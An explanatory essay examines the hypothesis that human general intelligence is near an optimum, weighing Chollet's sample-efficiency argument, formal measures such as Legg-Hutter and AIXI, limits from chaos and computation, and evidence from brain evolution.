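# Whether human intelligence is near an optimum that AI can exceed only in some abilities

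## What the hypothesis claims

The near-optimality hypothesis is the claim that human general intelligence is already close to the best that any system, living or artificial, could attain. It contradicts an expectation that dates back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as the last invention people would ever need to make. Much of the debate since then has assumed that machines could far exceed human general intelligence and has focused on how soon they will. Supporters of the hypothesis doubt that assumption. They accept that AI will outdo people at many things, as calculators and chess programs already do, but expect its lead to be limited to particular abilities such as speed, memory and well-trained skills.

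Writers in this debate use the terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" loosely. AGI commonly means an AI that can do everything a human can do. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, dispute that usage and ask whether humans are truly general themselves. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, defines AGI economically, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A workable middle course is to call a system an AGI if it is about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is far better than people, including large groups of experts, at virtually all of them. Some researchers set a higher bar. Hector Zenil of King's College London, interviewed in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence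 in Chatbots* (2026), reserves the word for a system that predicts flawlessly wherever prediction is possible, a test that a machine could fail and still be well beyond every human.

### Three claims that tend to travel together

1. Human general intelligence is near the best attainable.
2. AI will therefore exceed people only in some abilities.
3. AI agents (systems that pursue a goal through many steps and act through tools) pose a different risk if they have such an uneven profile than a general superintelligence would.

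The hypothesis claims that AI can exceed people in only some abilities because human intelligence is near an optimum. But an AI can be uneven for unrelated reasons, such as training data that were rich in some subjects and thin in others. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. They base this on rejecting the idea that intelligence runs along a single line, which doesn't require people to be near a limit.

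Near-optimality alone does not explain why present AI systems do better than people on some tasks and worse on others. Suppose people are about as good as anything could be at learning from scant evidence. A machine might one day match them at this and keep its advantage in speed and memory. It would then do much better than people on some tasks, equally well on others, and worse on none. Near-optimality limits only how far a machine can exceed people, so it cannot explain why present systems fall below the human level on some tasks.

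The claim about risk is even more independent. In the Windows on Theory post *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (December 2017), a computer scientist sided with "the alarmists" about technology whose makers cannot fully predict its behaviour, but found the emphasis on "intelligence" unhelpful because the individuals who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone. If that is right, an agent could do serious harm without being close to superintelligent, and proof that human intelligence is near an optimum would offer little reassurance.

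### Chollet's ball

The current form of the hypothesis comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. He set it out in March 2026 in a series of posts on X, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*. Chollet objected to treating intelligence as an unbounded number, like height, as if a future AI could have an IQ of 10,000. Intelligence, he wrote, is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because once a ball is nearly spherical, further polishing changes very little.

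The posts build on Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* summarises as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". Its main ingredient is usually called sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* gives a rough estimate that a person hears and reads around 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) between birth and adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is a gap of at least 50,000 to one in text alone. The gap puts current machines low on Chollet's scale, but it doesn't show how near the top people are, because people could learn far more efficiently than machines and still be far from the optimum.

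Chollet conceded that smart individuals are not quite at the bound yet, and that machines will have "many advantages besides intelligence", such as faster processing, unlimited working memory, and unlimited storage with perfect recall. He added that people can mostly get these advantages too, through external tools. His claim therefore concerns one ratio and sets no limit on total ability.

Even on those terms, "marginal" gains near the top of a bounded scale can have large effects. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a chain of 100 steps without error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%. Whether sample efficiency behaves like this is an open question, which the comparison to a nearly round ball does not settle.

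Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, holds the rival view that a model's intelligence grows roughly as the logarithm of the resources that go into it, which Notes from the Circus describes in order to attack. Returns diminish on this curve too, since each equal gain takes several times the resources of the one before, but a logarithm has no ceiling. Evidence that progress is taking more resources therefore fits Altman's view as well as Chollet's. Only a curve that flattens at a definite height would favour Chollet's.

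Smith suggested a narrower version of the idea a year before Chollet's posts. He proposed that people may be highly specialised in a few tasks, such as finding patterns in sparse data and forming judgements from them, and close to the theoretical maximum only in those. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but only fairly smart when discussing where to have lunch. AI may far surpass Tao at mathematics but never be much better than thoughtful people at deciding where to have lunch. This version is easier to defend, partly because it makes no claim about general intelligence.

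### The essays of 2017 and their critics

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for WIRED, the technology writer Kelly (2017) asked bluntly, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" His starting point was that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, yet nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter. He added the engineering rule that no design can be best at everything at once. He compared this with physical ability, where machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but after two centuries of industry no single machine beats an average person at all of these.

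Kelly's case for a limit is weaker. He argued that every physical quantity is finite, so reason must be finite too, and that humans might be at the limit. But a finite limit can be far away. The speed of light is finite, and it is about thirty million times a sprinter's speed. Kelly presented near-optimality as a possibility that his opponents had not ruled out, and his argument supports little more than that.

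Chollet's essay of the same year, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", argued against a different idea, that an AI slightly smarter than people would design a smarter one, and so on, soon leaving humanity behind. He argued that general intelligence does not exist, because the "no free lunch" theorem establishes that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, and because every known intelligence is specialized, an octopus's for being an octopus and a human's for being human. He also held that minds grow only together with bodies, surroundings and culture. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the process "advances at a roughly linear pace", and objects that he takes the past as proof of the future. The 2017 essay placed the obstacle in the environment around the mind, whereas the 2026 posts describe a bound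 on intelligence itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in December 2017 with MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He accepted the theorem and denied its relevance. Across every conceivable universe no predictor beats guessing, but the actual universe is orderly, and some methods cope with more kinds of order than others. His example is a run of coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for one bent coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession does better across the board. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads equal to

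(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives tails a probability of 1/6. After a couple of hundred flips of the bent coin, it does about as well as the rule made for that coin, and it can learn any other bias too. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, its prediction stays near one half, while a person spots the pattern and predicts the next flip. Yudkowsky placed Solomonoff induction above the person. It is an ideal method that weighs all computable explanations by their simplicity, and no ordinary computer can carry it out.

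The example answers the claim that "general" has no meaning by showing that generality comes in degrees and that humans are not at the top. But a weaker form of the near-optimality claim survives, because the only thing the example places above people cannot be built. The important question is how much room there is between the two for systems that can be built.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that humans are probably closer to the least intelligent species able to start a technological civilisation than to the most intelligent one possible, and that they filled the niche because they got there first. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly in "Is 'intelligence' a simple scalar quantity?", part of the online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree with Kelly and Chollet that intelligence is not a single number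 and that progress can hit bottlenecks and plateaus, but they see no reason why a plateau should fall near the human range. They point out that animal intelligence is also many-sided, yet humans still outclass chimpanzees. This shows that large gaps in intelligence are possible even if it is many-sided, but it doesn't settle whether there is such a gap above humans.

### Optimal relative to what?

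"Near the best attainable" has no truth value until someone fixes the tasks, the resources and the reasoner.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the programmer Alex Towell challenges Chollet on tasks. He accepts that people are close to optimal in sample efficiency, but only on the kind of problem their ancestors faced. People can hold about seven items in mind at once, so they have to simplify. This works well when a problem breaks into small parts and badly when hundreds of variables interact. His example is protein folding, where people struggled for decades until AlphaFold, an AI system, learned to predict the shapes. Towell relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, and Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet applies equally to him. But the theorem is not needed for his more modest point that a mind can suit one family of real problems and be poor at another.

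Whether an intelligence is near an optimum also depends on its resources. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) traces rapid learning, the habit of breaking problems into parts and the growth of culture to limits on people's time, computation and communication. A mind might make the best possible use of one lifetime and one brain and still fall far short of what is possible for a system that can copy what it has learned directly into another machine. Evidence that people are optimal under human constraints therefore supports a weaker claim than the hypothesis that AI can exceed people only in some abilities.

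The hypothesis also depends on whether AI is compared with an unaided brain, a person with tools, or an institution. Chollet's remark about external tools shifts the comparison from the unaided brain to the person with tools. Towell argues that this shift fails for working memory, because a person can record 500 variables in a notebook but must still relate them a few at a time. Letting that person run AlphaFold might get around this limit, but if the tools include AI, the limit of human ability rises with each new model and no result could count against the hypothesis. A fair test therefore requires specifying in advance which tools people may use.

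### Headroom

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, calls the room above human ability "headroom". For a single task, headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. This gap can be small in two ways.

A task can be so easy that people already do it perfectly. In noughts and crosses, a careful player never loses, and a superintelligence could do no better against a careful opponent. A task can also be so unpredictable or so hard that no reasoner could do much better than people do. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. With Yudkowsky's bent coin, a person who has noticed the bias and always says heads will be right 73% of the time, and no reasoner could improve on that.

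Heninger and Johnson give weather more than about ten days ahead as a real example of a limit on prediction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion quotes, go further. They think that few real tasks are like chess, where people are limited enough for AI to far surpass them, and that many tasks have an "irreducible error" which people have almost reached. As a test of their view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

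A low ceiling, however, is a property of the task and isn't evidence that human minds are good. A toddler is as near the optimum at guessing coin flips as a professor is. If many tasks had low ceilings, they would limit a superintelligence even if human minds were mediocre. Such results therefore support the prediction that AI's lead will be uneven, but they don't support Chollet's ball analogy, in which human intelligence is itself near the optimum.

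### Quality, speed and numbers

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which help show what the hypothesis leaves open. A system with a quality advantage reaches conclusions that people would miss however long they had. A system with a speed advantage does the same thinking as people but faster; at a thousand times human speed, it would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. A collective advantage comes from having more minds or coordinating them better. Smith stresses this last advantage. Birth rates limit the supply of human minds, while building another data centre allows more AI agents to run in parallel.

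Near-optimality denies only a large advantage in quality. Someone could accept all of Chollet's argument and still expect machines to outproduce every human institution.

The usual word for the resulting pattern of strengths and weaknesses is "jagged". It comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues on management consultants who used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. With GPT-4, the consultants worked faster and better on most tasks, but did worse on one that looked similar and was just beyond the model's abilities. The frontier was the uneven line between tasks the model could do well and tasks it could not. "Jagged" now also describes AI systems themselves, as in the title of The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. A system with a jagged profile has a different pattern of abilities from humans,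 with some far above human level and some below it. Researchers can also calculate a jaggedness index from the spread of a system's scores across tasks.

### What the hypothesis predicts

If human general intelligence is near the best attainable, several things should follow.

- Where researchers can calculate the best possible answer to a reasoning problem, able people with the same information should come close to it.
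- On unfamiliar tasks with few examples to learn from, AI should level off only a little above the best people as developers add computing power, while it keeps climbing wherever speed, memory or practice decides.
- Where a machine wins by a wide margin, extra time, practice and simple tools should let people recover most of the difference.
- The levelling-off should also appear in systems that never learned from human examples. If it appears only in those that did, the training data are the likelier cause.

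It would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if a machine learned new skills in many fields with much less experience than the best people need and no more built-in knowledge than they have. Today's AI systems are better at some abilities than others, but this is very weak evidence either way, because the same unevenness would appear if their training favored some abilities or if AI still had much further to improve.

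## Theoretical limits on any reasoner

Chollet's comparison of intelligence to a nearly round ball assumes that intelligence can be placed on a scale with a maximum. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published one such scale in 2007, and Chollet published another in 2019. Neither publication includes a measurement of where people fall on its scale.

### Chollet's ratio

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates a learner from the skill it acquires. The learner practises a task and produces a "skill program", a fixed procedure that must handle new situations without further help. A chess engine is a skill program, and the intelligence behind it belongs to its programmers, who could also have written programs for many other problems. Chollet measures intelligence by how much information a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

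He counts information in bits of program. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s with r to work from. If H(s | r) is close to zero, r already contains nearly everything there is to know about s. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough, L the learner's starting state, and T the shortest program that gets every practice case right. Chollet defines three quantities, each as a share of the length of S:

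- Generalisation difficulty, GD = H(S | T, L) / H(S). This is how much of S is still missing for someone who has T and L.
- Priors, P = (H(S) − H(S | L)) / H(S). This is how much of S the learner's starting state already supplies.
- Experience, E. At each practice step, this counts the relevant information that is new to the learner, adds up the steps and divides by H(S).

Generalization difficulty (GD) is often above zero because the shortest rule that fits past cases leaves out information that new cases may require. Chollet gives a small example. A learner sees two labelled points on a line: −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero". The next point, −0.1, turns out to be true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

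Each task then contributes the learner's skill multiplied by

GD / (P + E),

and Chollet averages this over tasks, giving more weight to the tasks that people value more. Suppose S is 1,000 bits long. A learner starts with 200 of the relevant bits and gets the other 800 from practice, so P is 0.2 and E is 0.8. If T and L together leave 300 bits missing, the ratio is 0.3 / 1.0, or 0.3. A slower learner needs to go through the same practice twice. Chollet keeps counting information as new until the learner has absorbed it, so E doubles to 1.6 and the ratio falls to about 0.17.

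This ratio has an upper limit. Every bit of S that a learner ends up with must come from its starting state or from practice. Leaving aside lucky guesses and small constants, a learner that ends up with all of S therefore has a P + E of at least 1. GD is a share and cannot exceed 1, so neither can the ratio. The best any learner can do is waste none of the relevant information it receives.

How much people waste is an empirical question. Nobody can calculate the ratio for a person directly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. In 2019 Chollet saw "no a priori reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound", and thought that engineers might build systems that generalise better than people do. His 2026 claim that people are already close to the bound therefore needs evidence beyond the formula.

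The ratio also leaves out computing time and energy, which Chollet lists as other kinds of efficiency. A machine that took a year to find the pattern in three examples would get the same score as a person who found it in a minute.

### The Legg-Hutter score and AIXI

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". After each action, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. If the coins are fair, even a perfect agent can do no better than always guessing one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

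An agent's score is the sum of its results in every environment that a computer program can describe:

score(agent) = Σ 2^(−K) × V.

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, with a maximum of 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 20-bit description counts for 1/1,024 as much as one with a 10-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

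The score is higher for agents that can do many different things. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, scores very low because it can do nothing else. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher.

No agent scores higher on this scale than AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and rules out or downgrades those that fit its observations badly. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action and chooses the best. AIXI is the best agent on average, but a more specialised algorithm can beat it on a particular set of tasks, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 Google DeepMind report that they have since revised. Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute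 K for every environment, and the planning would be infeasible even if one could.

Legg and Hutter did not place people on this scale. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but thought it hard to know how they would do in complex ones without experiments, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They said the human score might not be that high compared with some machine-learning algorithms. Legg and Veness (2011) warn in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

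The idea of being "near the top" of this scale has a further problem, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator, and this has only a limited effect on pure prediction. The complexity of a computable sequence limits how many errors Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor on which AIXI builds, makes on it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors.

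Agents that act have no such protection. Unlike a predictor, which learns the right answer after each wrong guess, an agent does not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a language that gives a lot of weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows one fixed policy, but never rewards it again once it departs from that policy. An AIXI agent that uses this language sticks to the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. Because it never tries anything else, it never discovers that the penalty isn't real.

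Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the scorer uses a different language from AIXI's own. They also prove that, for any computable policy, some choice of language puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. This applies to people, if human behaviour is computable, and also to an agent that always presses the same button. A claim that people are near the maximum of the Legg-Hutter score therefore means little until someone justifies the choice of language.

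Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could depend on the choice of language, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if the language was simple. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* considers a similar remedy, allowing only languages with a short translation to and from some standard one, but objects that this moves the problem to the choice of standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) attempts to extend the theory to many interacting agents but still faces the difficulty, again noting that a badly chosen weighting can stop AIXI from ever settling on optimal actions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them.

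The theory implies, fairly robustly, that a reasoner that can examine more hypotheses can extract more from the same data. Algorithms designed to approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, although Genewein and colleagues add that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing power for each equal gain. Chollet treats processing speed as an advantage "besides intelligence", but speed can also raise his ratio, because a learner with more computing power may need fewer examples.

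### No Free Lunch

Chollet used the "no free lunch" theorem in 2017 to argue that general intelligence does not exist. To illustrate the theorem, suppose someone has to predict the third of three coin flips from the first two, and all eight possible sequences count equally. For any first two flips, the third is heads in one sequence and tails in the other. Every prediction rule therefore gets exactly four of the eight sequences right.

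A mind can therefore be near-optimal only for a particular distribution of problems. Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that the actual universe is orderly. By 2019 Chollet had accepted much of this, writing that the no-free-lunch theorem assumes a uniform distribution over all possible problems, whereas the laws of physics make the universe a specialised environment. The weights in the Legg-Hutter score are one attempt to specify a better distribution, and AIXI is the best agent for it.

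The theorem alone can neither refute the near-optimality hypothesis, as Towell wants it to, nor support it. It leaves open which real problems should count. Chollet answered this in 2019 by restricting the measure of intelligence to tasks that matter to people, because he saw no other scope that researchers could meaningfully address.

That restriction makes the hypothesis more plausible, but partly by definition. Chollet himself pointed out that intelligence tests include only tasks that people can perform, since others would be pointless. He also noted that human ability depends strongly on the number of dimensions in a problem. People are excellent at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and effectively unable to do it in four dimensions. Depending on the number of dimensions in its puzzles, a test could therefore rank people anywhere from near the top to near the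 bottom. Many problems in statistics and engineering have hundreds of dimensions, so some tasks that matter to people do not suit the human mind.

### Chaos

Some limits do not depend on a definition of intelligence. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, an initial error e becomes e × 2^(t/d) after t days. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerable size M, which happens after

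t = d × log₂(M / e) days.

If forecast errors double every d days, measuring the starting conditions k times more precisely extends the forecast by d × log₂(k) days. If errors in weather forecasts doubled every 1.5 days, for example, a tenfold improvement in measurement would add about 5 days, a thousandfold improvement about 15, and a millionfold improvement about 30. The gains are smaller if the smallest errors grow faster than the large ones.

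Heninger and Johnson conclude that better measurement brings only logarithmic returns. They note that short-range forecasts have improved roughly linearly over time, and guess that this is because exponentially growing computing power is being applied to an exponentially harder problem. Even unlimited intelligence could not continue this improvement forever. No instrument is perfectly precise, and quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which chaos can amplify until it affects events on a human scale.

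This argument applies to exact predictions of a chaotic system's behaviour beyond its horizon, such as whether it will rain in a given town on a day three months from now. It may also apply to some human behaviour. Heninger and Johnson report evidence that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and think it likely that some important aspects of what people do are unpredictable in principle. They consider it an open question whether chaos dominates the brain as a whole.

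The argument from chaos does not apply to many other problems. The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not, which is why a climatologist can say that July will be warmer than January, though in some systems the statistics themselves change chaotically. A mathematician looking for a proof, or a programmer looking for a bug, already has all the information the answer requires. Chaos also limits control less than it limits prediction. A pilot cannot forecast every gust on a long flight but can correct the course after each one. The plans that chaos limits are those that depend on exact long-range predictions.

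The weather example also sets a high human baseline, because the limit of about ten days is for large computer simulations. A person who looks at the sky does far worse, so even here there is plenty of room to improve on the unaided brain, though there may be little room to improve on a national weather service.

### Hard computations

Other problems are hard because they have too many possible answers. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to choose from. With 30 cities there are more than 10^30, far too many for any computer to check one by one. Computer scientists suspect, but have not proved, that no method can find the shortest route quickly in every case, and this limit would apply to a superintelligence too.

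Genewein and colleagues list limits of this kind among the constraints on superintelligence, but add that these limits usually concern the worst case. Approximate methods often do well with far less computation. For example, a delivery company does not need the perfect route if it can find one that is only 1% longer.

The salesman's problem also shows that these limits are a poor guide to how close people come to the optimum. Chollet cites experiments in which people found nearly optimal routes through a small number of points on a flat map, in a time that grew roughly linearly with the number of points. No reasoner could improve much on those routes. But people do badly on very large maps. And when the experimenters asked for the longest route instead, a similar task that is also hard in the worst case, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

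Similarly, chess has too many possible games to search exhaustively, so nobody can compute perfect play, but chess programs are still much stronger than any person. Even when no reasoner will ever reach the limit on a task, there can be room to do much better than people.

### DeepMind's case against a plateau

Computers have several advantages over brains, and these advantages grow as hardware improves. Genewein and colleagues list six of them. The last column below groups them by Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence.

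| Advantage | What it allows | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | More steps of thought, or more parallel ones, in the same time | Speed |
| Working memory and memorisation | Holding and recalling far more than a person can | Quality, if the system can relate what it holds |
| Independence from one machine | Moving to faster or more efficient hardware, perhaps while running | Speed |
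| Exact copying | Duplicating, pausing or restoring a system with all its memories | Collective |
| Sharing of experience | Passing on what one copy has learned to the others | Collective |

Genewein and colleagues set against these a list of limits that no AI can escape. Physics restricts how fast signals travel and how much computation a given amount of energy can support. Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather run in real time unless someone can simulate them well enough. Building things takes time and materials. Measurements are incomplete, and complexity theory and logic rule out some computations altogether. The researchers say, however, that it is hard to tell from this list whether a superintelligence could, for example, "cure" ageing.

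After weighing the two lists, they think AI will probably not level off around human ability, at least counting what many AI systems can do together. They expect its eventual level to depend on diminishing returns or hard limits in the growth of computing power.

Their qualification about collectives matters because developers may become able to run far more copies of AI systems. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, then round the result down from 11.25. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so for every copy of an AI system that developers can run today, they could run more copies than there are people on Earth. The near-optimality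 hypothesis does not rule out this collective advantage, so someone who accepts the hypothesis can also accept DeepMind's judgement.

The case that a single system will think much better than a person is weaker. Genewein and colleagues think the theory of AIXI gives some reason to expect that present methods could lead to superintelligence without hitting a fundamental obstacle, but they say these arguments are incomplete and inconclusive. They also accept that progress may be uneven, with AI surpassing humans in some abilities but not others.

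Fast communication, one of the advantages in the table, might even be a handicap. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind discuss an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, compact concepts because they can communicate only slowly. A machine that exchanges data very quickly may not need such concepts and may never learn to form them. Genewein and colleagues treat this as part of a wider "abstraction barrier" and leave open whether training on human data is enough to overcome it.

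### Can people borrow the advantages?

In his 2026 posts, Chollet replies to lists like DeepMind's by arguing that people can get most of a machine's speed and memory from external tools. For some tasks he is clearly right. In 2019 he cited multiplying two 10-digit numbers as a problem that needs more working memory than people have, but a ten-year-old can do it with pencil and paper, using the method taught in schools. The method requires attention to only a few digits at a time, because the rest are on the paper.

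Towell objects that a notebook stores items without relating them. This can be a serious limitation, because 500 variables form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. A researcher who spent ten seconds on each, without sleeping, would need two weeks for the pairs and six and a half years for the groups of three.

Some patterns can be detected only by considering many variables together. Suppose a lamp lights when an odd number of eight switches are up. If someone sets the switches at random, the positions of any seven give no clue to whether the lamp is on. A person who can consider only seven switches at a time could conclude, however long they looked, that the switches do not affect the lamp.

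But once somebody has explained the rule, a child can apply it by walking along the row and keeping track of whether the count so far is odd or even. In principle, a patient person with enough paper could carry out any computer program by hand, including AlphaFold, Towell's main example. So Towell goes too far when he suggests that serial work with notes must lose the patterns that matter. However, a notebook does not provide a way to find the rule, or enough time to apply it when that takes trillions of steps.

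Protein folding is also weaker evidence for his view than it looks. Biologists may have failed for decades because they lacked data and algorithms, not only because they could not hold enough variables in mind. People designed the program that finally solved the problem.

These points support only a narrower version of Chollet's claim. Tools make up for a small working memory when a person already has a method that breaks the problem into a manageable number of small steps. When people still have to find the method, or the steps would take many lifetimes, a machine's extra speed and memory determine whether anyone finds the answer. Chollet came close to conceding this in a 2019 footnote, where he wrote that external resources make the human intellect more general, but only incrementally.

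## Evidence from evolution and the brain

Biology offers indirect evidence about how close human intelligence is to an optimum. Natural selection has acted on nervous systems for some 600 million years, so any easy way to make brains think better should already be in use.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this thought into a test for drugs and other interventions meant to improve healthy people. They call it the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They accept three kinds of answer.

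- Changed trade-offs: the change used to cost more than it was worth, but circumstances are different now.
- Value discordance: the change gives people something they value but doesn't help them leave descendants.
- Evolutionary restrictions: the change would have helped, but evolution had no means of making it, got stuck on the way, or has not had enough time.

The same test applies to any weakness in human thought that a machine might lack. If none of the three answers fits, what looks like a weakness may be the best any mind can do.

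### The cost of a larger brain

The most obvious way to improve a brain is to make it bigger, but one obvious obstacle is the energy a bigger brain would need. The adult human brain is about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. *From fossils to mind* reports that a child's brain accounts for more than 60% of the body's resting energy use while connections between neurons are forming fastest. *The restless brain* reports that performing a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%, so the brain uses nearly as much energy at rest as it does during hard thinking.

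*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* estimates that the 16 billion neurons of the human cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, use 249 kilocalories a day, and that a cortex of 100 billion would use about 1,555. At that rate, doubling the human cortex would take roughly the energy in one extra chocolate bar a day. Foragers who often went hungry would have struggled to find that much more food, but many people today could get it easily, so the trade-off between brain size and energy has clearly changed.

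Wiring limits are stronger evidence for an optimum, as *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American article by Douglas Fox, explains. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which can connect to more partners. Larger neurons sit farther apart, so they need longer axons (the fibres that carry signals between them), and signals take longer to arrive. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40%. Wiring also takes up a growing share of the brain's volume as brains get bigger. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks it very likely that adding neurons brings diminishing returns.

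Brains save wiring by keeping most connections short and dividing work among specialised regions, but messages between distant regions then need more relays. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* recommends considering what it takes to build connections together with what it takes to send signals along them. Fox cites evidence that saving too much wiring is harmful. Martijn van den Heuvel's team found higher IQs in people with shorter paths between brain areas. In a study of only 29 people, Edward Bullmore's team found better working memory in those whose brain areas communicated more directly.

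Primates partly avoid this problem because their neurons hardly grow as their brains get larger. A human brain fits around 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with the same number would weigh 45 kilograms if it followed the usual rodent pattern. The rodent design was near its limit, but a biologist who had studied only rodents might have wrongly concluded that this was true of brains in general.

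Noise limits how much further neurons can shrink. An axon fires when enough ion channels (protein valves in its wall) open together, but heat sometimes opens one by accident. Simon Laughlin of Cambridge and his collaborators calculated that in axons about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. This is the best evidence that brains have reached a physical limit, but the limit applies to axons that depend on ion channels. Laughlin doubts that brain function has any hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead.

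Birth and childhood also limit brain size. A baby's head has to pass through a pelvis that must also suit walking upright. Children could grow more after birth instead, but Bostrom and Sandberg point out that a slower childhood was much riskier for foragers than it is today. Caesarean sections have also loosened the limit on head size, but far too recently for human brains to have evolved in response.

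Another argument for an optimum comes from similarities between the brains of distantly related animals. Gerhard Roth of the University of Bremen told Fox that the brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look nothing alike, yet their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events share the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, there may be little room left to improve it. This argument is closer to Chollet's claim than the evidence about size, because it concerns how brains process information. But all these animals build their circuits from neurons. Heinrich Reichert of the University of Basel compares evolution to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts. Even the best design evolution could reach under such constraints might be a poor one.

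### Trade-offs between abilities

Psychologists have argued that some mental abilities have a best level, and that going beyond it does harm. They reason that if more memory or concentration were always better, evolution should have produced it long ago through small chemical changes in the brain.

Whether more persistence helps depends on how persistent someone already is. Suppose a forager picks 10 berries from a bush in the first minute, 6 in the second, 3 in the third and 1 in the fourth, and needs two minutes to walk to the next bush. Including the walk, the forager averages 3.3 berries a minute by leaving after one minute, 4 after two, 3.8 after three and 3.3 after four. A drug that made people stay twice as long would help someone who used to leave after one minute and harm someone who used to leave after two.

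Some drug experiments fit this pattern. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, which keeps people awake, improved performance only in participants with lower IQs. Farah and colleagues found in 2009 that amphetamine helped low scorers on a word-association task and hindered high scorers.

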